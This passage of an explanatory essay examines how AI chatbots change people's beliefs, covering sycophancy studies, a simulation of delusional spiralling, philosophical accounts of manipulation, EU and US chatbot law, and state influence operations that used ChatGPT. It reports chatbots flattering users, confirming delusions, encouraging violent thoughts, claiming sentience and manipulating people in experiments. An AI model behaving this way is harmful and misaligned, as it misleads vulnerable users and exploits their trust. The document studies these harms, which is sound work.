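Trial results also depend on the condition being treated. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* pools ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds a moderate benefit (d = 0.40), which means the average chatbot user does better than about 66% of the comparison group. Results varied a good deal between the individual studies. Eight studies of anxiety showed practically no benefit (d = 0.03).

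Relief from symptoms doesn't show that a belief has changed. If a chatbot told the employee from the previous section every evening that everything would be fine, the employee might feel less anxious that night but still expect just as strongly to be fired over the mistake. To distinguish relief from a change in belief, a trial would need separate ratings of expected harm and fear, as in exposure therapy.

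### When agreement counts as evidence

Reassurance can strengthen a harmful belief. Chatbots tend to agree with users and validate what they say (sycophancy), partly because companies train them on feedback from users who like agreement.

Suppose the woman who thinks there is a 30% chance that her friend has dropped her shares this suspicion with a chatbot, and the chatbot agrees. If she believes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, her confidence rises to 46%. After two more agreements, it is 77%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the true likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing. Nobody set out to deceive her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues more generally that examples chosen to fit a user's first guess make the user more confident in it without bringing them closer to the truth.

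Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this into a simulation. A user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of it, the more often she states it.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
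3. It replies either impartially, with one of the facts at random, or sycophantically, with whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

She therefore gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twelve more replies on one side than on the other will take her past 99% confidence.

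The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user almost never became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous when the chatbot was impartial, but did so in half the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate rose significantly. A chatbot that made up claims at random did less damage than one that made up agreeable claims. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from several leading models in 2025 were sycophantic.

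Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced these spirals but didn't end them. A calculation from the simulation's settings shows why. Suppose the chatbot always chooses the more agreeable of its two true facts. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one fact supports her, compared with 40% for an impartial reply. Such support deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, but she gives it 1.5. Once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the replies on average push her further from the truth, even though they are all true. Unlike GPT-4o, which misled people with mostly accurate claims because the researchers had told it to, this chatbot misleads her just by choosing agreeable facts.

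Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She fared far better. When the chatbot made things up and was sycophantic most of the time, she noticed and stopped relying on it. Moderate sycophancy still raised her risk, and a truthful but selective chatbot was more dangerous to her than a lying one because selection is harder to spot. But if chatbots differ in sycophancy as she expects, a standard result in probability shows that such spirals occur in at most about 1% of conversations.

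Real users can ask a doctor or stop typing, but the researchers' simulated user has no other source of information. Their ideal reasoner is therefore not quite the most resistant user one could hope for, although they treat it that way. Still, knowing about sycophancy doesn't always help real people. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off his family. He kept spiralling even after he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy.

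### How often it happens

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The second figure is probably too low, because people who act on a false belief may not come back and tell the chatbot.

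These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, ahead of making things up. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse without noticing.

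*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might be ill whether or not they used a chatbot. "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

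*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at individual cases, using 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers looked only at people who had come to harm, so these percentages don't measure how chatbots behave with ordinary users. Chatbots may be almost as sycophantic with people who are not harmed.

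### What to measure before deploying a helpful persuader

As when testing a model of belief change, a developer needs people's own ratings of their beliefs and a comparison group. Software that looks for manipulative wording can't replace these. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found that the manipulative strategies they detected were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. A trial of a therapy chatbot should also include an ordinary chatbot, to separate the value of the therapy from that of having any chatbot to talk to. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

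Fact-checking individual claims is a start in testing a chatbot's accuracy, but a chatbot that presents true facts selectively can pass. A better test includes people whose belief is true and checks that the chatbot doesn't talk them out of it. The developer should also instruct the chatbot to argue for something false and see whether it refuses.

To test whether a change in belief lasts, researchers should include a follow-up analysis that assumes everyone who dropped out returned to their old belief. To test for spillover, they should ask about topics the conversation never touched. Costello, Pennycook and Rand included three real conspiracies in their list of theories for a similar reason. If belief in those falls too, the chatbot may be making people doubt everything.

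Long sessions and loyal users are weak evidence that a chatbot helps people, because they can also be signs of dependence. In the chat logs of people who came to harm, conversations went on much longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. A more informative test would be to take the chatbot away for a few weeks and see how people cope, and to measure whether they see less of their friends and family while they have it.

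Serious harm is the hardest to measure because it is rare. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but could not establish how often several of the main risks occur. Small trials can't settle this, because a harm that none of 106 users suffers could still have a true rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 2,000 would take about 6,000 users without a single case, so someone with the authority to step in or switch the chatbot off has to keep watching for harm after its release.

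## Telling help from manipulation

A therapist and a swindler can work from the same model of belief change, so the model alone doesn't distinguish help from manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulation from the question of when manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden manipulates the terrorist, but most people would think this justified. A mugger who threatens someone with a knife does wrong without manipulating them, because the threat is open.

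### Four accounts and their counterexamples

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Few real manipulators achieve anything like this, and someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would cover guilt trips, but it would also cover graphic pictures of the harm smoking does and dressing up for a job interview.

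Massimo Renzo, one of the philosophers the encyclopedia discusses, argues for a stronger version, in which manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, and turn people's efforts to respond to reasons against them. This fits the man on the fake dating site, who updated his beliefs correctly on forged messages, as the scammers needed him to. It remains unclear which reasons matter. Someone who guilt-trips a friend into visiting a dying parent may help the friend respond to a moral reason while interfering with their response to a prudential one.

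Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, without the person knowing or being able to find out easily. People can allow for an influence they know about, as a shopper allows for a salesman's commission, but not for a hidden one. On their account, manipulation includes lying as well as secretly playing on emotions or on mental shortcuts such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

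A teenager who nags for a new phone is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation is always hidden. The parent knows what the teenager wants and buys the phone anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping and temptation are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation, so the person is behaving manipulatively but hasn't manipulated anyone. That may be true of a clumsy guilt trip, but nagging is open and works because the parent notices it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues instead that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

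Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug would upset the doctor, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could refuse but would find it awkward. Shakespeare's Iago is a counterexample, since he ruins Othello with insinuations and a planted handkerchief rather than pressure. Open pressure can also be innocent, as when a library fines people for returning books late. Most philosophers who take this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

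Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This account covers Iago, and also a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory by selecting suggestive facts, because each fact can be true while the resulting belief is false. Emotional blackmail is harder to explain this way, because if a man says he will end a friendship unless he gets his way, and means it, the friend who believes him has made no error. In 2025 Noggle extended the account, arguing that pressure leads people to make a different mistake, which is to act against their own better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone may not have made that mistake either, having reasonably judged that a quiet house is worth the money.

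Philosophers also disagree about who decides what counts as a fault. Suppose a father wrongly believes that a vaccine is deadly and terrifies another parent with stories about it. If manipulation means causing what the influencer regards as a fault, he isn't manipulating the other parent, but if the test is whether the fear is actually misplaced, he is. A chatbot may have no view about what counts as a fault. Michael Klenk avoids this difficulty by treating manipulation as negligence, in which the influencer pursues an effect without caring whether the method gives people good reasons. That could describe a company that trains a chatbot to earn approval and never checks how it does so.

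Manipulation could also be defined as influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness in judgement, which combines several of these accounts. Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978. It covers Iago, and it covers nagging if a parent's tiredness counts as a weakness. But it also counts friends who secretly plan a surprise party as manipulators, and it doesn't explain what hiding and exploiting have in common. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether that feature is a problem.

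### What formal logic adds

Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, use logic to separate what a target ends up believing from what the persuader knows and expects. In slightly simplified notation, a persuader i persuades a target j of a claim φ if

$$\text{Persuades}(i,j,\varphi) = K_i\,[i]\,X\,B_j\,\varphi$$

This means that i knows (K) that i is deliberately bringing it about ([i]) that at the next moment (X) j will believe (B) the claim. Deception adds the condition that i believes the claim will be false:

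$$\text{Deceives}(i,j,\varphi) = \text{Persuades}(i,j,\varphi) \wedge B_i\,X\,\neg\varphi$$

Deception is malevolent if the deceiver thinks that holding the belief will be bad for the target, benevolent if the deceiver thinks it will be good for the target, and reckless if the deceiver doesn't know which.

In one example, an online bot tells John, who has back pain, that a painkiller isn't addictive, even though the bot knows it is. John concludes that the drug is his only good option and takes it, so the bot has deceived him malevolently. His wife Ann then hides the pills. She also influences him, but by removing an option rather than changing a belief.

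Under this definition, a bot that led John to the same false belief with carefully chosen true statements would also be deceiving him, because deception depends on the belief he ends up with, not the words that produced it. But the logic has no condition for secrecy, so it classes secretly steering someone towards a true belief as ordinary persuasion. It also treats belief as all or nothing.

*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) addresses both limitations. It defines manipulation by belief change, intent and concealment, whether or not the manipulator says anything false. For example, a manipulator could present a true argument against a belief and withhold another that supports it.

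They apply this to a real conversation with a man who later received a nine-year sentence over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He told a chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose, and it replied that this was very wise. In their reconstruction, his belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, then falls to 0.4 when he asks why it is wise. The chatbot answers that he is very well trained, and this flattery brings the belief back to 0.8 indirectly, by removing his doubt.

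Brännström and colleagues use "concealment" to mean this indirectness, in which the target accepts each link in a chain of arguments but sees no direct connection between the first argument and the final belief. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. A therapist who asks questions until the patient reaches a new conclusion also intends the change of belief and brings it about through intermediate steps, so good therapy seems to meet all three conditions. The researchers also had to assume what the man and the chatbot believed, because a transcript doesn't show it. A program of this kind can therefore show that a conversation is manipulative only if those assumptions are right.

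Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, don't try to define manipulation. They treat influence as acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and group the possible reasons under five headings:

- Secrecy: the person doesn't know that someone is trying to influence them, or doesn't know how.
- Harm: the influence leaves someone worse off.
- Agency: it removes options, attaches costs to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist.
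- Privacy: it relies on personal information that the person didn't expect anyone to use in this way, or on mass surveillance.
- Exogeneity: it puts other people's interests ahead of the person's own, or gives one group power over another.

Privacy and power are useful additions, because the four philosophical accounts barely cover them. If a company infers from someone's posts that they are depressed and times its advertisements accordingly, there is a problem even if the advertisements are honest. But the framework doesn't rank these concerns, and most of them have exceptions. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that hides a stroke patient's true progress to help them recover.

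### When influence produces its own approval

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad that their beliefs changed can fail to distinguish help from manipulation, because the change may also have altered how they judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can show Bob material that will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him, even though he originally wanted never to see such material.

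A patient in exposure therapy may also hate the first session and be glad of the later ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematical structure stays the same. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish treatment from indoctrination.

Relying on the person's original preferences creates a different problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may encourage this thinking, even if he would have come to question it later. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious for many uses.

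One of the cautious rules allows an AI system to act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as happy with its behaviour as with its doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. It might permit exposure therapy if the patient already thinks that losing the fear is worth the distress of treatment.

Later approval is still some evidence. It counts for more if the person agreed to the method beforehand and still approves after learning how it worked and spending some time away from whoever influenced them. A user's gratitude at the end of a chat meets none of these conditions.

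### Six questions, in order

These questions can be put to a therapist, an advertiser or the developer of a chatbot:

1. Was the aim disclosed? The person should know who is trying to influence them and towards what. "I'm here to help" is not enough if the speaker earns a commission.
2. Did the person consent to this kind of influence? A patient can agree to exercises that include surprises without approving each surprise. But someone who agrees to use a search engine hasn't agreed to let it change their politics.
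3. Are the claims true? The overall impression matters as well as each statement. One check is whether the person would reach the same conclusion after seeing the facts left out.
4. Can the person contest the influence or leave? They should be free to disagree, ask someone else and stop without being punished for it.
5. Who benefits? The answer should include money, data and continued use, and should go by what the person regards as a benefit.
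6. Would the method still work if someone explained it to the person? If not, the influencer should be able to say why.

The order of the questions matters because people can't consent to an aim they don't know about or effectively contest facts that someone has hidden from them. The question about benefit comes late because good intentions make it easy to excuse failures on the earlier questions.

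If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, we can reasonably presume that the influence is wrong. The influencer then has to show that the benefit is large by the person's own standards and that no honest method would have done as well. This follows a view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that manipulation is presumptively wrong but sometimes justified. In one of its examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may well have been right, though helping her without manipulation would have been better.

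The answer to the last question can be a reason to look closer, but it doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulative. Explaining a surprise party in advance ruins it, even though the party is harmless, while nagging works just as well on a parent who understands it.

### Applying the questions to four cases

In the first case, a patient who is afraid of spiders agrees to exposure therapy. In the second, a doctor tells a nervous patient that a procedure hardly ever hurts, knowing that it often does, in the hope that confidence will reduce the pain. In the third, a company's general-purpose chatbot, using only true statements, secretly encourages lonely users to contact their friends. In the fourth, a swindler invents an online romance to get money.

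| Question | Exposure therapy | Placebo-like reassurance | Secretly benevolent chatbot | Romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim disclosed? | Yes | In part: the patient knows the doctor wants to help | No | No |
| Consent to this kind of influence? | Yes | To the procedure, but not to a false reassurance | No | No |
| Claims true? | Yes, if the therapist doesn't promise complete safety | No | Yes | No |
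| Free to contest or leave? | Yes | Yes, but without the facts needed to decide | Free to leave, but unable to contest a hidden aim | Formally, but the swindler makes leaving painful |
| Who benefits? | The patient | The patient, if it works | The user, if the company has judged correctly | The swindler |
| Works if explained? | Yes | Perhaps less well | Probably | No |

The romance scam fails on every question. The victim may still defend the swindler for months, which is another reason not to rely on approval from someone who is still being influenced.

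Exposure therapy passes, but the freedom to leave can conflict with earlier consent. A patient may ask the therapist in advance not to let them give up easily, then beg to stop halfway through. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. A therapist can encourage the patient to stay a little longer, especially if they agreed on this beforehand, but should not prevent the patient from leaving. Therapists also need to watch for the kind of pressure in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, because a patient may continue only to avoid disappointing the therapist.

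The doctor's reassurance is false but may help the patient. Bonnet and colleagues would call it benevolent deception, or reckless deception if the doctor doesn't know whether it will help. The doctor could usually help about as much by saying something true and encouraging, such as that most patients find the pain bearable, if they do.

Even true information has to be framed somehow, and patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. Some people argue that choosing the more persuasive wording can't be manipulative, because the doctor has to choose one or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. The doctor can easily reduce the effect of the framing by giving both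 figures.

The philosophical accounts disagree most about the secretly benevolent chatbot. If manipulation is hidden influence, the chatbot is manipulative as long as it also exploits some weakness in how users decide. But it applies no pressure and leaves users with accurate beliefs, so it isn't manipulative if manipulation means pressure or causing faulty beliefs. Renzo would object that manipulating people even for their own good imposes an aim on them.

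Applying the six questions gives a clearer answer. The company didn't disclose its aim or ask for consent, though it could have done both with one sentence and an off switch. The chatbot would probably still work with those additions, so the secrecy is hard to justify. The company is also deciding how a great many people should live, and if it is wrong about what is good for them, they don't know enough to object.

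### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025. According to the Act's preamble, a company can break the ban without intending harm, and the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment carried out to medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent.

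The ban is much narrower than any of the philosophical accounts. An AI-run romance scam that takes someone's savings would probably meet every condition, and is also ordinary fraud. The secretly benevolent chatbot probably falls outside the ban because it does no significant harm. The doctor's reassurance is a matter for medical law, since no AI system is involved.

Article 50 of the Act sets separate disclosure duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 2 August that these rules were in effect, although penalties for high-risk AI were on hold. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same starting date and says that companies that make or use AI must also label content that looks authentic but isn't. Later that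 month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models.

BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives a different date for the marking duties, 2 December 2026, and adds that two more categories of banned practice took effect alongside them. The later date may reflect a transition period for systems already on the market in August. Companies can check which date applies to them on the European Commission's *AI Act* page and in the amended law.

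These duties would require the secretly benevolent chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, but not that it is trying to get users to call their friends.

In the United States, many chatbot rules come from individual states, and legislatures change them often. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred AI systems from conducting therapy, though licensed therapists may still use them for tasks such as administration.

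An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who discloses that the bot is a bot can still conceal who is paying for it without breaking that law.

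## How covert campaigns use knowledge of their targets

People who run a covert campaign can use knowledge of their targets at four stages: choosing whom to approach, gaining trust, choosing a message and adapting to replies. The campaigns that investigators have exposed did all four to some degree. In most of them, the operators knew a good deal about groups of people but very little about individuals.

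Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what an operator typed into ChatGPT but not what the same operator did with other companies' tools. It can report only on operators it has caught.

### Choosing whom to approach

The scammers behind the fake dating agency let their targets select themselves. A man who answers such an advertisement shows he would like the offer to be real. In the single-belief model, this is a preference in favour of the claim, and the scammers learned of it without studying anyone in advance. A chatbot handled the early flirtation, which presumably left the staff more time for men who had already shown interest.

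Political campaigns often approach someone who already has an audience. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation and an Iranian one that both did this. The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), its operators also said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and offered online publications their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

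It is much easier to work out what an editor or a head teacher wants than what a stranger believes. The editor of a small outlet that covers the Middle East wants well-written articles about the region, and can publish one without agreeing with it.

### Gaining trust

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It had real employees in the region, who did its research in good faith and wrote much of what it published, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an invented persona. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Russians had used ChatGPT to write reports about pay, hiring and firing, which is partly why OpenAI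 thinks they controlled the centre and weren't just observing it.

Honest staff make a front harder to expose. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the International Burke Institute, the Russian front with the copied articles, listed real experts who had never agreed to appear, including some at the Council. A suspicious reader could have discovered this by emailing one of them. An email to a researcher at the Social Research Center, however, could have brought a sincere reply from someone who believed in the job.

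Other operators pretend to work for an organisation. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts, active mainly during working hours in mainland China, whose operators wrote messages supposedly from staff at three organisations concerned with geopolitics. They also used ChatGPT to translate what looked like social engineering attempts from Chinese into English.

### Choosing a message and adapting to replies

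Dark Clark's fakes played on local fears and resentments. Johnson describes fake audio clips in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. The operation was also linked to a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Anyone following the news could have guessed that such a rumour would spread during the protests, so the operators did not need to know anything about individual Bolivians.

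By contrast, the dating scammers estimated each day how much they could still take from each man. These estimates are a crude agent-level model, because they predict what one person will pay but leave out what he believes.

The Russian operators wrote reports too, but mainly to tell their superiors what they had done. The Iranians produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, as well as drafts and pitches for their invented journalists. The news reports on the two operations mention no attempt to track how a particular reader's beliefs changed from one message to the next. One reason may be that propagandists rarely find out whether they convinced a reader, so they get much less feedback than fraudsters, who know the same day whether a target has paid.

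### How far the October operations reached

OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and few score above 2. CyberScoop reported that in June 2026 OpenAI gave a 1 and a 2 to two campaigns linked to China, one of which used fake American accounts to join the opposition to data centres. Dark Clark received a 5 and Bogus Bylines a 4. According to Johnson, these were the first campaigns OpenAI had rated as high-impact.

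Dark Clark's rating is based on the fact-checks and official denials its stories provoked, and on the events set off by the trick on the Peruvian schools. A Peruvian outlet reported a school event featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian independence leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

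Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but the operation's social media posts attracted few likes, views or replies. NPR reports that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone can sign up and post without an editor's approval.

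A high rating means that a story spread, but people may not have believed it. The officials who denied the rumour about La Paz's water had heard it, but it is unknown how many residents believed it or for how long.

The operators' own reports are even less reliable evidence of a campaign's success. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they hadn't caused, and staff who must justify their jobs have good reason to do this. A defender who obtains such reports should look for outside confirmation before treating a campaign as a success. OpenAI's checks suggested that false stories placed in established media reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts.

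### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long history of fake whistleblower videos.

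NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning when asked about it. It found that AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, did the same and cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

A chatbot that repeats a claim can look like a second witness. Suppose a voter gives the accusation a 10% chance of being true and thinks such a video is twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. Watching the video raises this to 18%. The voter then asks a chatbot, which confirms the story, and treats the confirmation as three times as likely if the story is true. The probability rises to 40%. But if the chatbot has only absorbed the video's claim, its answer adds no evidence and the voter should have stayed at 18%. (A voter who knew that Storm-1516 had made the video should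 not have moved at all.)

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and so helped it reach a broader audience. The added authority is plausible, but the broader reach is harder to judge because the article gives no figure for how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or just benefited from them.

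Chatbots don't always fail like this. In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though AI summaries above search results did worse. Timing may explain part of the difference, because when a claim is only hours old, there may be no reliable account of it for a chatbot to find, a gap researchers call a data void. The council's article recommends that chatbots warn users when they find little information or only weak sources, as many search engines already do.

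### Modelling individuals or cutting costs

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, come closer than any other published material to showing a political campaign with models of individuals. In the Lawfare podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discuss the "Smart Propaganda System" described in the documents. It collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas designed to last. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy seems to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

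Documents like these can show what a company has built or hopes to sell, but not whether its profiles predict how people will respond. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became famous for claiming that it could target American voters by personality, but later admitted that it hadn't used psychological profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

Evidence that operators model individuals would be convincing if it showed them predicting how particular people would respond and treating those people differently as a result. Of the cases here, only the dating scam clearly comes close, and its scammers predicted payments. The political cases mostly show operators producing content more cheaply or to a higher standard. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that generative AI has certainly made influence campaigns faster and larger. When the technology became widely available,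 researchers expected it to make campaigns more sophisticated.

OpenAI thought the October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. In 2020, for example, Russia recruited freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. They did not rely on volume, since almost 100 articles in 15 months is a modest output for seven supposed journalists. The Russians used AI mainly to save work, and Linvill notes that using it helped to get them caught.

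### How persuasive AI is in experiments

It isn't clear how much campaigns would gain from building profiles of individuals. In large experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the most important factor was how much factual information a model's replies contained. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of this work, personalising the messages had only small effects, and model size was not a main factor either. However, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ partly because the two teams defined and carried out personalisation differently.

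A conversation may also make a profile less necessary. The chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories worked from the reasons people had given for their beliefs, not from their age or personality. Those reasons may be more useful to a persuader than a profile. If so, privacy rules alone may not prevent targeted persuasion, since people volunteer their reasons as they talk.

A conversation can have large effects, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses other experiments that shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Akbulut and colleagues review studies in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade.

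Akbulut and colleagues wanted to measure manipulation in particular, and whether people act on their changed beliefs. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either read a set of information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model's hidden goal was to win them over to one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

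Afterwards participants gave a final rating and could act on it, first by agreeing to something in principle and then by committing money. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a company that tests its chatbot on health advice in Britain can't assume the risk is the same for financial advice in India.

The study distinguishes how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) from how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed (efficacy). More frequent manipulation was not consistently more successful, which fits the earlier result from Shen and colleagues. Reducing the number of manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies therefore reduces what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, but may not make the chatbot less persuasive.

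The efficacy measure counts every change of mind after the conversation, including changes that came from a fair argument, which is why the researchers call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. For ethical reasons, they couldn't expose anyone to serious harm, so the study can't show whether the model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

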